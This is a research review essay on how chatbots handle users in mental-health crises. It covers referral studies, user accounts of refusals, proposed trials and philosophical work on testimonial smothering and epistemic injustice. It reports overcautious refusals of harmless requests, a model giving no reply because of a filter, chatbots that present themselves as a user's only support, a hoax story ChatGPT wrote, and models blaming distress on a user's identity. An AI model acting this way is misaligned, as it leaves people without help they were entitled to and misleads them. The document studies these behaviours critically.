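In *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated referral from other kinds of support. They sent six models single messages that would oblige an American therapist to act at once, including threats of suicide, domestic violence and signs of psychosis. Clinicians checked whether each reply named the danger, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek help, gave a specific resource and invited them to keep talking.

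ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, always showed empathy and encouraged people to seek help, but it seldom gave a specific resource and never invited them to continue talking. Grok invited most people to continue but never gave a resource. When one person wrote that they intended to end the pain for good, ChatGPT replied that it could not offer the support they needed and closed the conversation without giving a number to call. Grok asked what had been weighing on them most but did not mention emergency help.

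Claude 3.7 did best overall, averaging 0.88 out of 1 across the five behaviours. Only Claude and Grok invited people to keep talking. Santos and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's method of training on written principles may explain Claude's result, but they didn't test this. The study evaluated only 180 replies. Its published scores for single behaviours are all multiples of one-sixth, so some may rest on as few as six replies. The models date from 2025, so the rankings are weak evidence about current products.

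Judd and colleagues studied one model, OLMo-2-32b, in more depth, using the same five behaviours. It is an earlier model from the institute that made Olmo 3. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors, such as a job loss, hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one at a time and in an order that varied between clients. Each participant put the statements into their own words and assessed each reply before continuing, for a total of 829 replies.

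The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek help, whichever risk factor they had mentioned. It named a specific resource 41% of the time and invited further conversation 14% of the time. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. The researchers estimated statistically that a person who mentioned past self-injury in the seventh message had a 0.8% chance of being invited to talk further, about a sixth of the chance for someone who mentioned it in the first message.

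The odds of a specific referral were about 40 times as high for a past suicide attempt as for hopelessness. The nerve-pain question is closer to hopelessness, so on this evidence the person asking it would probably get sympathy and general advice to seek support, but might not get a number to call or be asked what they meant.

Because every message added a risk factor, the study can't separate the effect of more disclosures from the effect of a longer conversation. Comparing these conversations with equally long ones about something harmless would help. The study also doesn't show that post-training taught the model to withdraw. But OLMo-2's developers have released its training data and code, so researchers could look for the cause more easily than in a commercial model.

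These tests give much less evidence about how often models refer people who are in no danger. DistressBench and the two studies by therapists used only messages that signalled some risk, and generally treated more referral as better. Unnecessary referrals could still be common, because real crises are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a classifier caught 90% of them and flagged 1% of everyone else, it would wrongly flag about seven people for each one it caught. OpenAI acknowledges it must accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases.

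Some safeguards also react to the wrong signal. One model in DistressBench returned no text at all in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. It did so in 34.2% of conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

Even a well-timed referral may not lead to help. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that supports people by text message, is unsure who follows through on referrals and whether the handoff works. How people feel about receiving a referral may also affect whether they use it.

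### Two people who confided in ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg was a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who had left her job in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she told her parents about anxiety and poor sleep, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known she was suicidal.

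Months later the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. According to NPR, ChatGPT had recommended 988, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The family did not sue, and Reiley now campaigns for changes in the AI industry.

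The other case comes from an anonymous essay that Freedenthal quotes in Speaking of Suicide. The author, a software engineer with a husband and children, had suicidal thoughts so intense that she set an alarm for every three minutes and aimed to survive until the next one. When she decided to end her life, she first showed ChatGPT her suicide note.

ChatGPT told her the note was beautifully written and full of lies. It then disputed each of her reasons for dying, drawing on what she had told it in earlier conversations. She had written that she had failed everyone she loved, and it answered that she was measuring herself by an impossible standard. The author credits ChatGPT with saving her life. The passages Freedenthal quotes contain no referral, though the full reply may have included one.

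Both women told ChatGPT what they had told no one else. Rottenberg's case shows that a person can still die after a model gives the recommended referral. In the engineer's case, a tuned assistant argued against her despair using details specific to her, and she found this more useful than anything else available to her. A safety rule that allowed only a scripted referral would have prevented that reply.

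Neither case shows what would have happened with a different reply. Rottenberg might still have died if she had never used a chatbot, or she might have told her therapist. The engineer might have survived the night anyway. ChatGPT's reply to her worked partly because its confident judgement suited her circumstances. The same confidence could do harm if the model misunderstood someone's situation or supported their reasons for dying instead of disputing them.

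Public cases like these two are also a skewed sample. A person who survives can write an essay, and a death can lead to news coverage or a lawsuit, but someone who called 988 at a chatbot's suggestion and felt better is unlikely to write about it. Rescue stories can also be invented. Freedenthal mentions a popular account of ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack, which was a hoax that ChatGPT had written.

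Freedenthal counted 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025, and stresses that these links do not prove the chatbots caused the deaths. About 10% of Americans who die by suicide have seen a mental health professional in the week before, and that alone does not mean the professional did anything wrong. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the count of public cases whether chatbots increase or reduce suicides. To find out, they would need to follow many users after different kinds of reply, including users whose conversations would otherwise stay private.

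## What refusals and referrals do to the people who receive them

Most research on how refusals and referrals affect people relies on their own accounts. These accounts show several ways a cautious reply can hurt, though some people were later glad to have received one. The accounts can't show how often either happens, because the researchers had no comparison group that received a different reply.

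### How users and professionals rated refusals

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed study, *Beyond the Single Turn*. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 Americans who used language models for mental health support and 21 professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support specialists. They then interviewed six users and ten professionals. They counted a reply as a refusal if it failed, openly or tacitly, to engage in the way the context led the user to expect. Changing the subject or giving a referral instead of an answer could therefore count as a refusal.

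Only 13 of the 32 users said that a model had refused them when they sought support. To get ratings from everyone, the researchers gave participants written scenarios and asked how each refusal would affect the person in it, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, people rated the effects over days or months (4.07) better than those on the same day (3.49).

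These averages are close to neutral, but ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.70 for professionals and 1.92 for users. The gap between the two groups' averages is only weak evidence that they disagree, because it is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.5 if each person counts as one observation. The groups also rated different refusals, since users got scenarios that matched their own use of chatbots and professionals were assigned scenarios at random. The long-term ratings are predictions, because nobody had followed real users for months after a refusal.

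Most of the scenarios came from complaints. The team searched news reports and mental health forums on Reddit, found 18 usable cases among 2,791 results, and condensed them into seven scenarios. People who are satisfied with a refusal rarely post about it, so a more representative set of refusals would probably have received higher ratings.

### Expectations and misunderstandings

The interviews explain more than the ratings do. Tang and colleagues use them to divide the experience into five phases: the user's expectations, the moment of refusal, its wording, the referral, and what happens afterwards.

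Several users had come to see the model as a friend or ally. One had read newspaper articles about people who talked to chatbot characters and had heard acquaintances describe wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. A disabled woman used a chatbot companion to save her limited energy for the people in her life. Another user saw the model as just a machine but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help him during an online conflict.

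Tang and colleagues argue that post-training contributes to this reaction because developers train models to be warm and helpful, which makes a sudden refusal feel like the end of a relationship. If they are right, some of the pain that users blame on safety rules comes from the friendliness of the earlier replies. The interviews can't test this, because the researchers did not vary the model's tone.

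Both groups wanted the model to explain its limits at the start. One therapist compared this to the label on a medicine and suggested listing signs that the tool was no longer helping or had started to do harm.

Users were also hurt when a model misread them and refused to discuss subjects that weren't dangerous, which protected no one. A man over 65 mentioned that one drink now tired him more than two had when he was young. The model replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He no longer felt that it was on his side, and began to wonder how the system might use his words. When a woman was thinking about the ritual uses of a prayer, the model replied that it could not break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do.

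A dangerous request can hide an ordinary need. A therapist considering a user's question about where to find methamphetamine understood why a model would refuse, but she would have asked what the person wanted it for. Perhaps a landlord had offered to overlook the rent in exchange for the drug, in which case the person needed help with housing, and a refusal without that question would leave the need undiscovered.

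### The wording of a refusal

Users distinguished between hard refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. The disabled woman felt shame the first time she received a hard refusal, but she came to prefer them because she could at least tell that something she had said had triggered a safety rule. She found that soft refusals were "camouflaged" in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, which made it harder to trust the rest of what the model wrote. Developers who soften a refusal to spare people's feelings may therefore make it worse for regular users.

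People often took the wording of a refusal as a sign of whether they had done something wrong, and preferred replies that attributed the limit to the system. The same woman liked that Replika, a companion app, apologised and said it was still learning to talk about a subject. That explanation is kind, but it would be false if the developer had decided that the app should avoid the subject. A model could instead say that it has a rule against discussing the subject and that the user did nothing wrong by raising it.

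The professionals worried most about people who already felt hopeless. One therapist expected such a person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". This is the therapist's prediction, not a user's report, but it concerns the people for whom a badly worded refusal could be most dangerous.

### Referrals that people could not use

A referral is more useful to some people than to others. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, became angry and sad when ChatGPT advised him to seek help, but later decided the advice was right and wished he had listened to it sooner.

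The disabled woman was afraid to call 988 because the service had once checked her location and she knew a call could bring the police to someone's door. Tang and colleagues note that American crisis lines may trace a caller or involve the police if they believe someone is in imminent danger. The woman was also distressed when a refusal came with advice to take a walk outside, because the advice didn't take into account what disabled people are able to do.

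The man who had mentioned his drinking felt "infantilized" by the advice to see a doctor, since he knew that doctors existed. He compared it to the label on a headache remedy that tells people to get medical help after three days, which he thought almost nobody does. Someone who has had nerve pain for six years might react the same way to the suggestion to talk to a pain specialist.

The professionals generally still favoured referral, because they could not predict how a vulnerable person would interpret anything else the model wrote. But one acknowledged that giving only a phone number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested asking the person which of two services they would be more likely to use, so that they still had a choice.

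### What people did next

Some users Tang and colleagues interviewed came to accept the refusal. One decided the machine was only trying to be safe, but still felt nobody could help him. Another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which was more willing to guide her. If many people do this, refusals may only move risky conversations to systems with weaker safeguards.

One professional contrasted this with cases where a clinician has to report a client's suicidal intent. The client may feel betrayed and decide to say nothing more, but they can often repair the relationship later. The professional doubted that a model could repair its relationship with a user in the same way.

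In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked a different group of 53 American adults about a time they had turned to an AI agent in a mental health crisis. The charity Mental Health America recruited them through its website and newsletter. Of these adults, 33% had feared that other people would judge them, 32% had no access to a professional or a peer at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. One respondent had nobody available except the boyfriend they were having problems with. A referral sends these people back to the help they were avoiding or could not get.

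Afterwards, 60% took a step that the researchers classed as positive and supported by evidence. Some 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep. One respondent described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that calmed them enough to call their regular therapist in the morning. Others used it to express feelings they were afraid to show anyone, or to practise a difficult conversation.

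None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated with the repeated referrals and went to bed. This is limited evidence against referrals. Ajmani and colleagues do not report how many people received one, and only four described active suicidal thoughts, so many respondents may not have needed a crisis line. More than half had never tried a helpline. If 5% of such people called one, a sample of 53 would still contain no callers about 7% of the time.

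The 60% figure has limits too. Some people would have called their therapist or a friend even without the chatbot. Everyone in the survey had chosen to use AI, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. The survey also could not include anyone who had died.

Ajmani and colleagues recommend "bridge conversations", in which the model helps the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say. They based the idea partly on interviews with 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, who stressed the value of human contact. They add that such a conversation may be the wrong response when someone needs immediate help.

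### Abrupt refusal as a harm

Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people who had experienced mental health problems. They accepted only people whom a chatbot had affected badly, so the survey can't show how common such effects are. From the answers, they identified 19 kinds of harmful AI behaviour, including one they called "denial of service". One participant had asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the AI refused without properly explaining why or acknowledging the problem.

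About half of the 290 incidents interfered with the person's daily activities, and about half had effects that lasted for weeks or longer. These figures cover all 19 kinds of behaviour, and the researchers did not report refusals separately. Their findings are not fully independent of the two studies above, because Jina Suh is an author of all three.

The paper's fullest account of a refusal is a fictional story that the researchers assembled from survey responses. Jane, who is recovering from alcohol dependence, asks a chatbot late at night for ways to manage her cravings. It tells her to contact a hotline or a professional, and gives much the same answer when she rephrases the question. She concludes that she can't cope on her own. The story illustrates how a refusal could harm someone, but it is not evidence that one did. Jane also has withdrawal symptoms, and the story doesn't mention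 that alcohol withdrawal can kill. A better reply would have suggested ways to get through the cravings and asked about her symptoms, in case she needed medical care that night.

Chatbots' answers also harmed some people in this survey. One chatbot gave potentially harmful diet plans to somebody with an eating disorder. Another suggested that noises a person heard at home could be related to past schizophrenia, which made the person distrust their own senses. Judging a refusal fairly therefore requires considering what the model would have written instead. Chandra and colleagues also held workshops with seven people who had lived experience. The participants asked for empathy and clarifying questions, but they also wanted models to direct people to accessible help and to disengage safely after explaining their limits.

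In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) proposed the term Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm for the psychological harm that may result when a chatbot abruptly ends an emotional conversation for safety reasons, especially without a transition. They call it secondary because the safeguard causes it, much as a treatment can cause side effects.

Ni and Yang's article is a viewpoint and presents no original data. Its central example is one anonymised social media post by a user who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. The rest of the argument is an analogy with therapy. Therapists consider it unethical to end treatment without a transition, because the client may feel abandoned and stop trusting other sources of help. Ni and Yang argue that people who have confided in a chatbot can form a similar bond and suffer similarly when it breaks.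 They accept that a chatbot is not a therapist and has no professional duty to the user.

The analogy makes the harm plausible, but it can't show whether a refusal does lasting damage or causes only brief distress. The definition also requires the refusal to have caused the harm, which is hard to establish because someone in a crisis may feel worse after a refusal because the crisis was already deepening. To identify a case of secondary harm, researchers would have to know how the person would have felt after a different reply.

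Ni and Yang suggest a staged refusal as a remedy. The model would explain its limits before a crisis arises. When it had to stop, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the rule in plain words, offer at least two safe options, take responsibility for the limit and help plan what to do next. Tang and colleagues' interviewees asked for much of this. But some of the sample wording, such as an offer to take the next step "together", could strengthen the attachment that makes a refusal painful. Nobody has tested the full sequence, and it would be too slow for someone who has just taken an overdose.

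### When the user declines the referral

The people in these studies were describing chatbots from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones often keep talking to users who decline a referral. Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each referral, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended outside help at first. After the user declined it, all but the three that most persistently recommended help offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies.

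The chatbots differed greatly in how long they kept recommending help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the user first declined, though the Claude models went on asking about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. The chatbots that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. In each of the five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

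A person who talks to one of these newer models may be less likely to feel abandoned. The greater danger may be that they come to confide only in the chatbot, as Laura Reiley believes her daughter did.

Neither approach addressed why people turn help down. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping them from seeking it. That question could have brought out the disabled woman's fear of the police, or other users' fear of being a burden. Nepal and colleagues used no human participants, so their results don't show whether asking would help.

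### What a trial would have to measure

A trial would need to randomly assign people to different replies at the same point in a conversation. One group might receive only a referral. A second might receive the referral and an offer to keep talking. A third might receive both, and the model would also ask what was keeping them from seeking help and help them plan whom to contact. Volunteers who already use chatbots for support could consent beforehand. Every version would have to offer emergency help to anyone in immediate danger, so the trial could not test what happens when people at the highest risk receive no referral.

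The researchers should also vary the conversation before the refusal. If half of each group talked to a warm model and half to a plainer one, the trial could test Tang and colleagues' idea that warmth makes a later refusal hurt more. That would provide direct evidence on whether two aims of post-training, friendliness and caution, work against each other.

Participants would need to report their distress and shame within the hour, then again after a week and after several months, because the short-term and long-term effects may differ. The trial should record whether they contacted a helpline, a professional or a friend, not just whether they intend to. Nepal and colleagues note that programmes to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour.

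A count of calls would miss other outcomes that could show harm, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, unwanted police visits, a move to a less guarded chatbot and growing dependence on the model. The researchers should also ask whether people became less willing to disclose their feelings, a kind of self-censorship that some philosophers regard as an injustice. They would have to keep following participants who left the conversation, because the people hurt most by a refusal may leave first. Losing track of them would make refusals look safer than they are.

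The number of people a trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. Suppose 5% of people call a helpline after a bare referral and 8% do so after a conversation about what is stopping them. A trial would need about 1,060 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. To have the same chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.8% in the share of people who attempt suicide, it would need about 35,000 people in each group, and probably the cooperation of a large AI company.

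Even a trial of that size could mislead if it reported only averages. A firm referral might help people who can get care at a nearby crisis centre, while driving away people who fear the police or have already tried every service on the list. Before the trial began, the researchers would need to record what help each participant could realistically use, so that they could compare the effects of the replies among people with similar options.

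## Testimonial smothering and the credibility of people who suffer

A user who expects a scripted crisis response may leave out anything that would trigger it. Suppose someone with six years of nerve pain types, "Some nights I think about not being here. I'm not going to do anything. How do other people get through this?" They then delete the first two sentences and send only the question. The assistant may give good advice about sleep, but it will be answering a less serious question than the one the person has.

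Philosophers call it testimonial smothering when a speaker cuts their own account short because the audience seems unable to take it in. If the term applies here, the audience has wronged the speaker, even if unintentionally, and the deletion is more than a private choice.

### Being believed and having the words

Testimonial smothering builds on the work of the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In her opening example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood suspects that a family friend has murdered her fiancé. Her fiancé's father answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He may mean it kindly, since she is under great strain, but he uses a stereotype about women to silence her and so misses the truth, which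 is that she is right.

Fricker accepts that hearers need stereotypes to judge quickly whom to trust, and that some stereotypes are reliable. The injustice comes from stereotypes that embody a prejudice against the speaker.

Hermeneutical injustice, Fricker's other main concept, occurs when people can't make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. De Proost and Pozzi (2023), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice*, give the example of having postpartum depression before that concept was widely available. In the late 1960s, Wendy Sanford joined a group of women who were sharing such stories. She said that after listening for 45 minutes, she realized that what she and her husband had blamed on her was not a personal failing. Other people's testimony gave her the concept she had lacked. An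 assistant that discussed all suffering in the language of therapy might similarly leave its users without concepts they need to understand their experience.

### Quieting and smothering

In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, the philosopher Kristie Dotson (2011) distinguishes two results of hearers failing to give speakers what they need to be understood. In testimonial quieting, the audience does not recognise the speaker as a person who knows. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits the testimony in advance to what the audience has shown it can handle. One of her examples is African American women who say nothing about domestic violence because listeners might take it as proof of a stereotype about Black people.

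Dotson describes three circumstances in which smothering typically occurs, and Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, explains each of them:

1. The content is unsafe and risky. The audience could easily misunderstand it, and the resulting false beliefs could do harm.
2. The audience has shown the speaker that it is not competent to receive the content. Competence includes noticing when you have not understood, as a sensible layperson does at a physics lecture.
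3. The incompetence follows, or appears to follow, from pernicious ignorance. This is a predictable gap in what the audience knows, arising from its social position, that contributes to harm. The audience need not be to blame for it.

Warman applies these conditions to medicine. By one estimate from the 1990s, about two-thirds of women who have experienced domestic violence do not tell their clinicians. Some expect contempt or blame. Others fear that their abuser will find out, that doctors will examine their children for sexual abuse, or that they will be deported. Many of these fears are about what the clinician will do rather than believe, so Warman suggests widening the first condition to include harmful behaviour. The condition needs the same change for chatbot users, because a model's "beliefs" affect them mainly through its replies.

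### Ill people as knowers

Illness can itself reduce a person's credibility. As Warman reports, the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd describe increasingly subtle ways this happens. Clinicians may ignore what a patient says. They may listen but exclude it from their reasoning, because it seems uninformative or because of how the patient presents it. Or they may consider it but always give their own view more authority. Distress can make a patient seem irrational. Details with no medical use, such as which clothes don't touch the sore place, can make a patient seem unreliable, though they are much of what makes testimony useful to another patient.

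Video recordings of British emergency assessments show that a listener can ask for testimony and still fail to take it in. *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine* (Bortolotti, 2025) discusses two young people from these recordings. Robert said he felt miserable and suicidal. The practitioner remarked that he smiled at times, then got him to agree that he would not have ended his life that night. Robert left with advice to use a self-help website and continue with his university's counsellors. When Gemma said she was unable to eat, the practitioner asked whether she was trying to have whatever she fancied.

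Three months later, Robert had returned to the emergency department twice, once after an overdose, and Gemma had lost much more weight. Bortolotti acknowledges that better listening might not have prevented either outcome. She does not use the two cases to estimate how common such exchanges are. But the research team found that patients whose accounts were doubted felt less hopeful and less willing to seek help again.

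### Does the user's deletion count as smothering?

The message about nerve pain meets the first condition. "I think about not being here" can express a passing wish for relief or an intention to die, so an assistant could easily misread it. The user might lose the conversation they wanted, or worry that a crisis line will send the police, as one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees did.

The second condition fits a user who has already received a scripted reply to a similar sentence. It also fits the evidence that some models, such as OLMo-2, seldom invite people to say more. The case of a user who has only heard about such replies is less clear, because Dotson requires the audience to have demonstrated its incompetence. Warman thinks this is too strict, since a speaker can reasonably expect a bad reception based on how similar audiences behave. But reputations can be out of date. If the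 user's current assistant would have asked a sensible question, the user deleted the sentence because they misjudged the audience.

The claim that the failure comes from pernicious ignorance is more disputable. The case for it is that the raters who shape the replies may never have lived through what users describe. If raters cannot tell a chronic pain patient's weariness from an immediate danger, the assistant may learn to treat the two alike. This ignorance would be predictable, would follow from the raters' position in life and would harm some users. Pernicious ignorance need not be culpable, so the raters' good intentions would not rule it out.

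The case against calling this testimonial smothering is that a developer may know that most people who write such sentences are in no immediate danger, but refer them all anyway because it can't tell who the exceptions are. OpenAI accepts some false alarms for this reason, and most of the failures in DistressBench did not come from missing knowledge. On this view, the developer chose the script as a policy about risk, knowing the relevant facts. The policy burdens the user for the sake of other people's safety, which may or may not be fair but is not what Dotson described.

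One test is whether the developer would rewrite the script after learning how people in long-term pain talk about wanting to be dead. If so, the script came from ignorance; if the developer would keep it anyway, it came from policy. Both probably influence most products. Dotson's wording also allows a failure that only appears to follow from ignorance. A user who sees only the script can't tell the difference, but if appearance is enough, the condition excludes very little.

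McWilliams (2024), in *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice*, argues that injustice can lie in how a powerful audience reacts to testimony, as well as in a failure to hear, understand or believe it. This account fits the user who deletes the sentences because of what the assistant will do next, and it does not require proof of what the developer knew.

Joly Chock and Matheson's account in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* fits this user less well. They regard smothering as a kind of paternalism in which the speaker interferes with the audience's inquiry for the audience's own good. That describes someone who spares a frightened friend the details, but the user with nerve pain is protecting themselves.

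### Three objections

De Proost and Pozzi applied the concept of testimonial smothering to chatbots in 2023. They warned that people who repeatedly feel unheard may stop sharing sensitive matters such as suicidal thoughts. One objection is that a chatbot is not a hearer and has no prejudices in the ordinary sense, while Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer.

Fricker's account of power helps explain how a chatbot's script could silence users. A traffic warden influences how people park even when she isn't writing tickets, because drivers know that she could. Power can also operate with nobody exercising it, as when members of a social group don't vote because they have come to feel that politics is not for people like them. Similarly, a script can change what users write even if nobody at the company wants to silence them. This supports the claim that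 users are silenced, but it does not show that the model commits testimonial injustice, which by Fricker's definition requires a prejudiced hearer. A person can be that hearer, like the clinician De Proost and Pozzi imagine, who joins later and trusts the chatbot's assessment over the patient's own account.

A developer could also object that an assistant that replies to suicidal thoughts with a crisis number is being cautious about risk, not disbelieving the user, and has taken the thoughts seriously. Bortolotti answers a similar objection from Brent Kious and two colleagues, who worry that clinicians would have to believe a patient who denies a suicide attempt despite physical signs of one. She replies that epistemic justice does not require credulity. It requires hearers to explore what someone says before discounting it, unless they already have good reason for doubt.

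In the deleted sentences, the user wrote that they had thoughts of not being here but did not intend to act. An assistant that sends only a script acts on the first claim and disregards the second. Robert's practitioner did the reverse, accepting that he was safe that night but doubting that he was suicidal. People do conceal their intentions, so a user's claim that they don't intend to act deserves less trust than most reports of feelings. But an assistant can ask about it and still give the number. Bortolotti's principle gives no reason to delay emergency help.

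The third objection, which has the most evidence behind it, is that smothering may be worse with doctors and relatives than with machines. Many people tell a chatbot what they tell no one else, as Sophie Rottenberg and the anonymous engineer did. Pozzi and De Proost (2025), in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, acknowledge that a chatbot could reduce the fear of being judged. But a person who speaks more freely to a chatbot than to a doctor can still leave out the sentence most likely to trigger a scripted reply. Neither of De Proost and Pozzi's papers measures how often that happens.

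An experiment could test whether expecting a scripted referral makes people leave things out when they describe their suffering. Volunteers would first write privately what they wanted to say about a bad night, and then write the message they would actually send. The researchers would tell half of them that any mention of suicide brings a fixed referral, and the other half that the assistant will ask what they mean. If the first group left more out of their messages, expecting the referral would be the cause. A trained person would need to read the private accounts promptly in case someone was in danger, and volunteers who knew this might hold something back even in those accounts.

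### The people whose posts are in the corpus

The people whose accounts went into pretraining are in a different position because they did speak. Speakers smother their testimony when they limit what they say to suit an audience, and someone who described their bad nights on a forum in 2014 did not shorten the post to suit a language model.

Some people who write about their suffering on forums have probably smothered their testimony elsewhere. *CompAlssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen et al., 2026) cites research showing that anonymity helps people disclose online what stigma keeps them from saying offline. One post in the study came from a person who had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts. A corpus of forum posts can therefore contain accounts that clinicians never heard, although people choose what to reveal on forums too.

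Quieting comes closer, but it also describes an exchange between a speaker and an audience, and most of these authors were addressing fellow sufferers. José Medina's idea of agential epistemic injustice, which Bortolotti adopts, fits better. It covers cases where people contribute but others distort their voice or respond in a way that leaves the contribution without effect. Post-training distorts what patients said if it turns "it never left, but I stopped organising my life around it" into "many people find relief", and it leaves their contribution with little effect if it makes the account so rare that few users see it.

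The term also doesn't fit every case here. Medina is concerned with members of marginalised groups, and not everyone who posts about pain belongs to one. Leaving out a post doesn't always wrong its author, either. In *A Cautionary Tale*, Dotson describes epistemic exclusion as an infringement that reduces someone's ability to take part in a community of knowledge, and counts it as damaging when it is unwarranted, whereas withholding a false cancer cure is warranted. Some people might also object to a company using their posts at all, and leaving those posts out would do them no injustice.

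Participatory injustice is a further wrong and concerns who gets to help produce knowledge. The philosopher Christopher Hookway gives the example of a teacher who answers a student's requests for information but ignores a question meant to advance the discussion. The student may learn to stop asking. Pozzi and De Proost apply the idea to Karim, a chatbot that the start-up X2AI launched in March 2016 to support Syrian refugees in Lebanon. X2AI piloted it on only 60 Syrians, mostly men and boys, although more than a million Syrian refugees lived in the country. The company had adapted Karim from Tess, which supplemented human therapy in the United States, but no trained professional supervised Karim's conversations.

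Pozzi and De Proost argue that the makers of the chatbot Karim treated refugees as test subjects who could supply and receive information, rather than as people who could help decide what Karim should do. They compare this to medical practices in which, according to Carel and Kidd, patients report symptoms but have no larger part in the inquiry. The argument is conceptual and includes no interviews with Karim's users, and its claim about the company's prejudice is speculative. The project did hire Syrians to adapt the language to their dialect, so some took part, though in a narrow role. Karim also predates today's language models.

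The complaint applies more directly to post-training, where patients usually have no say in which replies about their illness count as good, even though they supply much of the raw text about living with it. Developers could change this by including patients among the raters, which would not require models to reproduce every post.

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of injustice that generative AI can produce.

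| Kind | What happens | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudice or falsehood from its training data | GPT-3.5 wrote that families bereaved by the Parkland school shooting were hired actors |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to discredit others | Users of Microsoft's image generator made racist propaganda |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents an experience it cannot interpret | Midjourney put broad American smiles on people from other cultures and centuries |
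| Hermeneutical access injustice | A model gives some groups worse information | GPT-3.5 gave different death tolls for the same airstrikes in different languages |

The Parkland case shows that a model can also harm people who suffer by repeating too much of its training data. The case comes from tests in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked models to write 100 false stories. GPT-3.5 wrote 80 of them in January 2023, and GPT-4 wrote all 100 that March. Post-training that taught a model to refuse such requests would protect the bereaved parents' credibility. Kay and colleagues do not estimate how common any of the four kinds is, and their examples come from models that are now old.

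### Replies that change the speaker's reasons

A model can treat someone's suffering as real and still replace their explanation of its cause. Goel and colleagues tested this with 1,307 social media posts, of which 1,154 expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 153 expressed loneliness without any sign of suicide risk. They made 16 versions of each post, which differed only in a sentence added at the start, such as "I'm an immigrant". Nine versions gave the writer a marginalised identity, four gave a majority identity such as white or straight, two said the writer was a student or a teacher, and one had no added sentence. Six models answered every version under two system prompts.

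The added identity made little difference to safety. Within each model, the rates of recognising suicide risk and of giving crisis resources differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. The identity did affect how some models explained the writer's distress. On the Reddit posts about suicide, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to the added identity, a link the post had not made, in 4.6% of replies when that identity was marginalised and 0.5% when it was a majority one. On the second set of posts, about self-harm, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen3.5-9B behaved almost identically, three other models showed a much smaller difference, and Phi-4-mini almost never made such attributions.

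Immigrants fared worst. Gemini linked their distress to being immigrants in 14% of replies to the Reddit posts and 34% of replies to the self-harm posts. The person who had lied to a therapist was also worried about paying the rent. One model mentioned "financial worries" when the post began "I'm White", but replaced this with "your immigration status" when it began "I'm an immigrant". Fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants offered resources meant for them, among the lowest rates for any group.

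Goel and colleagues call this compassionate othering, a term from research on how medical students write about refugee patients. It resembles what happened to Gemma, because in both cases a sympathetic listener reinterprets the problem without asking. It also shows why we can't tell whether a reply treats someone fairly by counting referrals.

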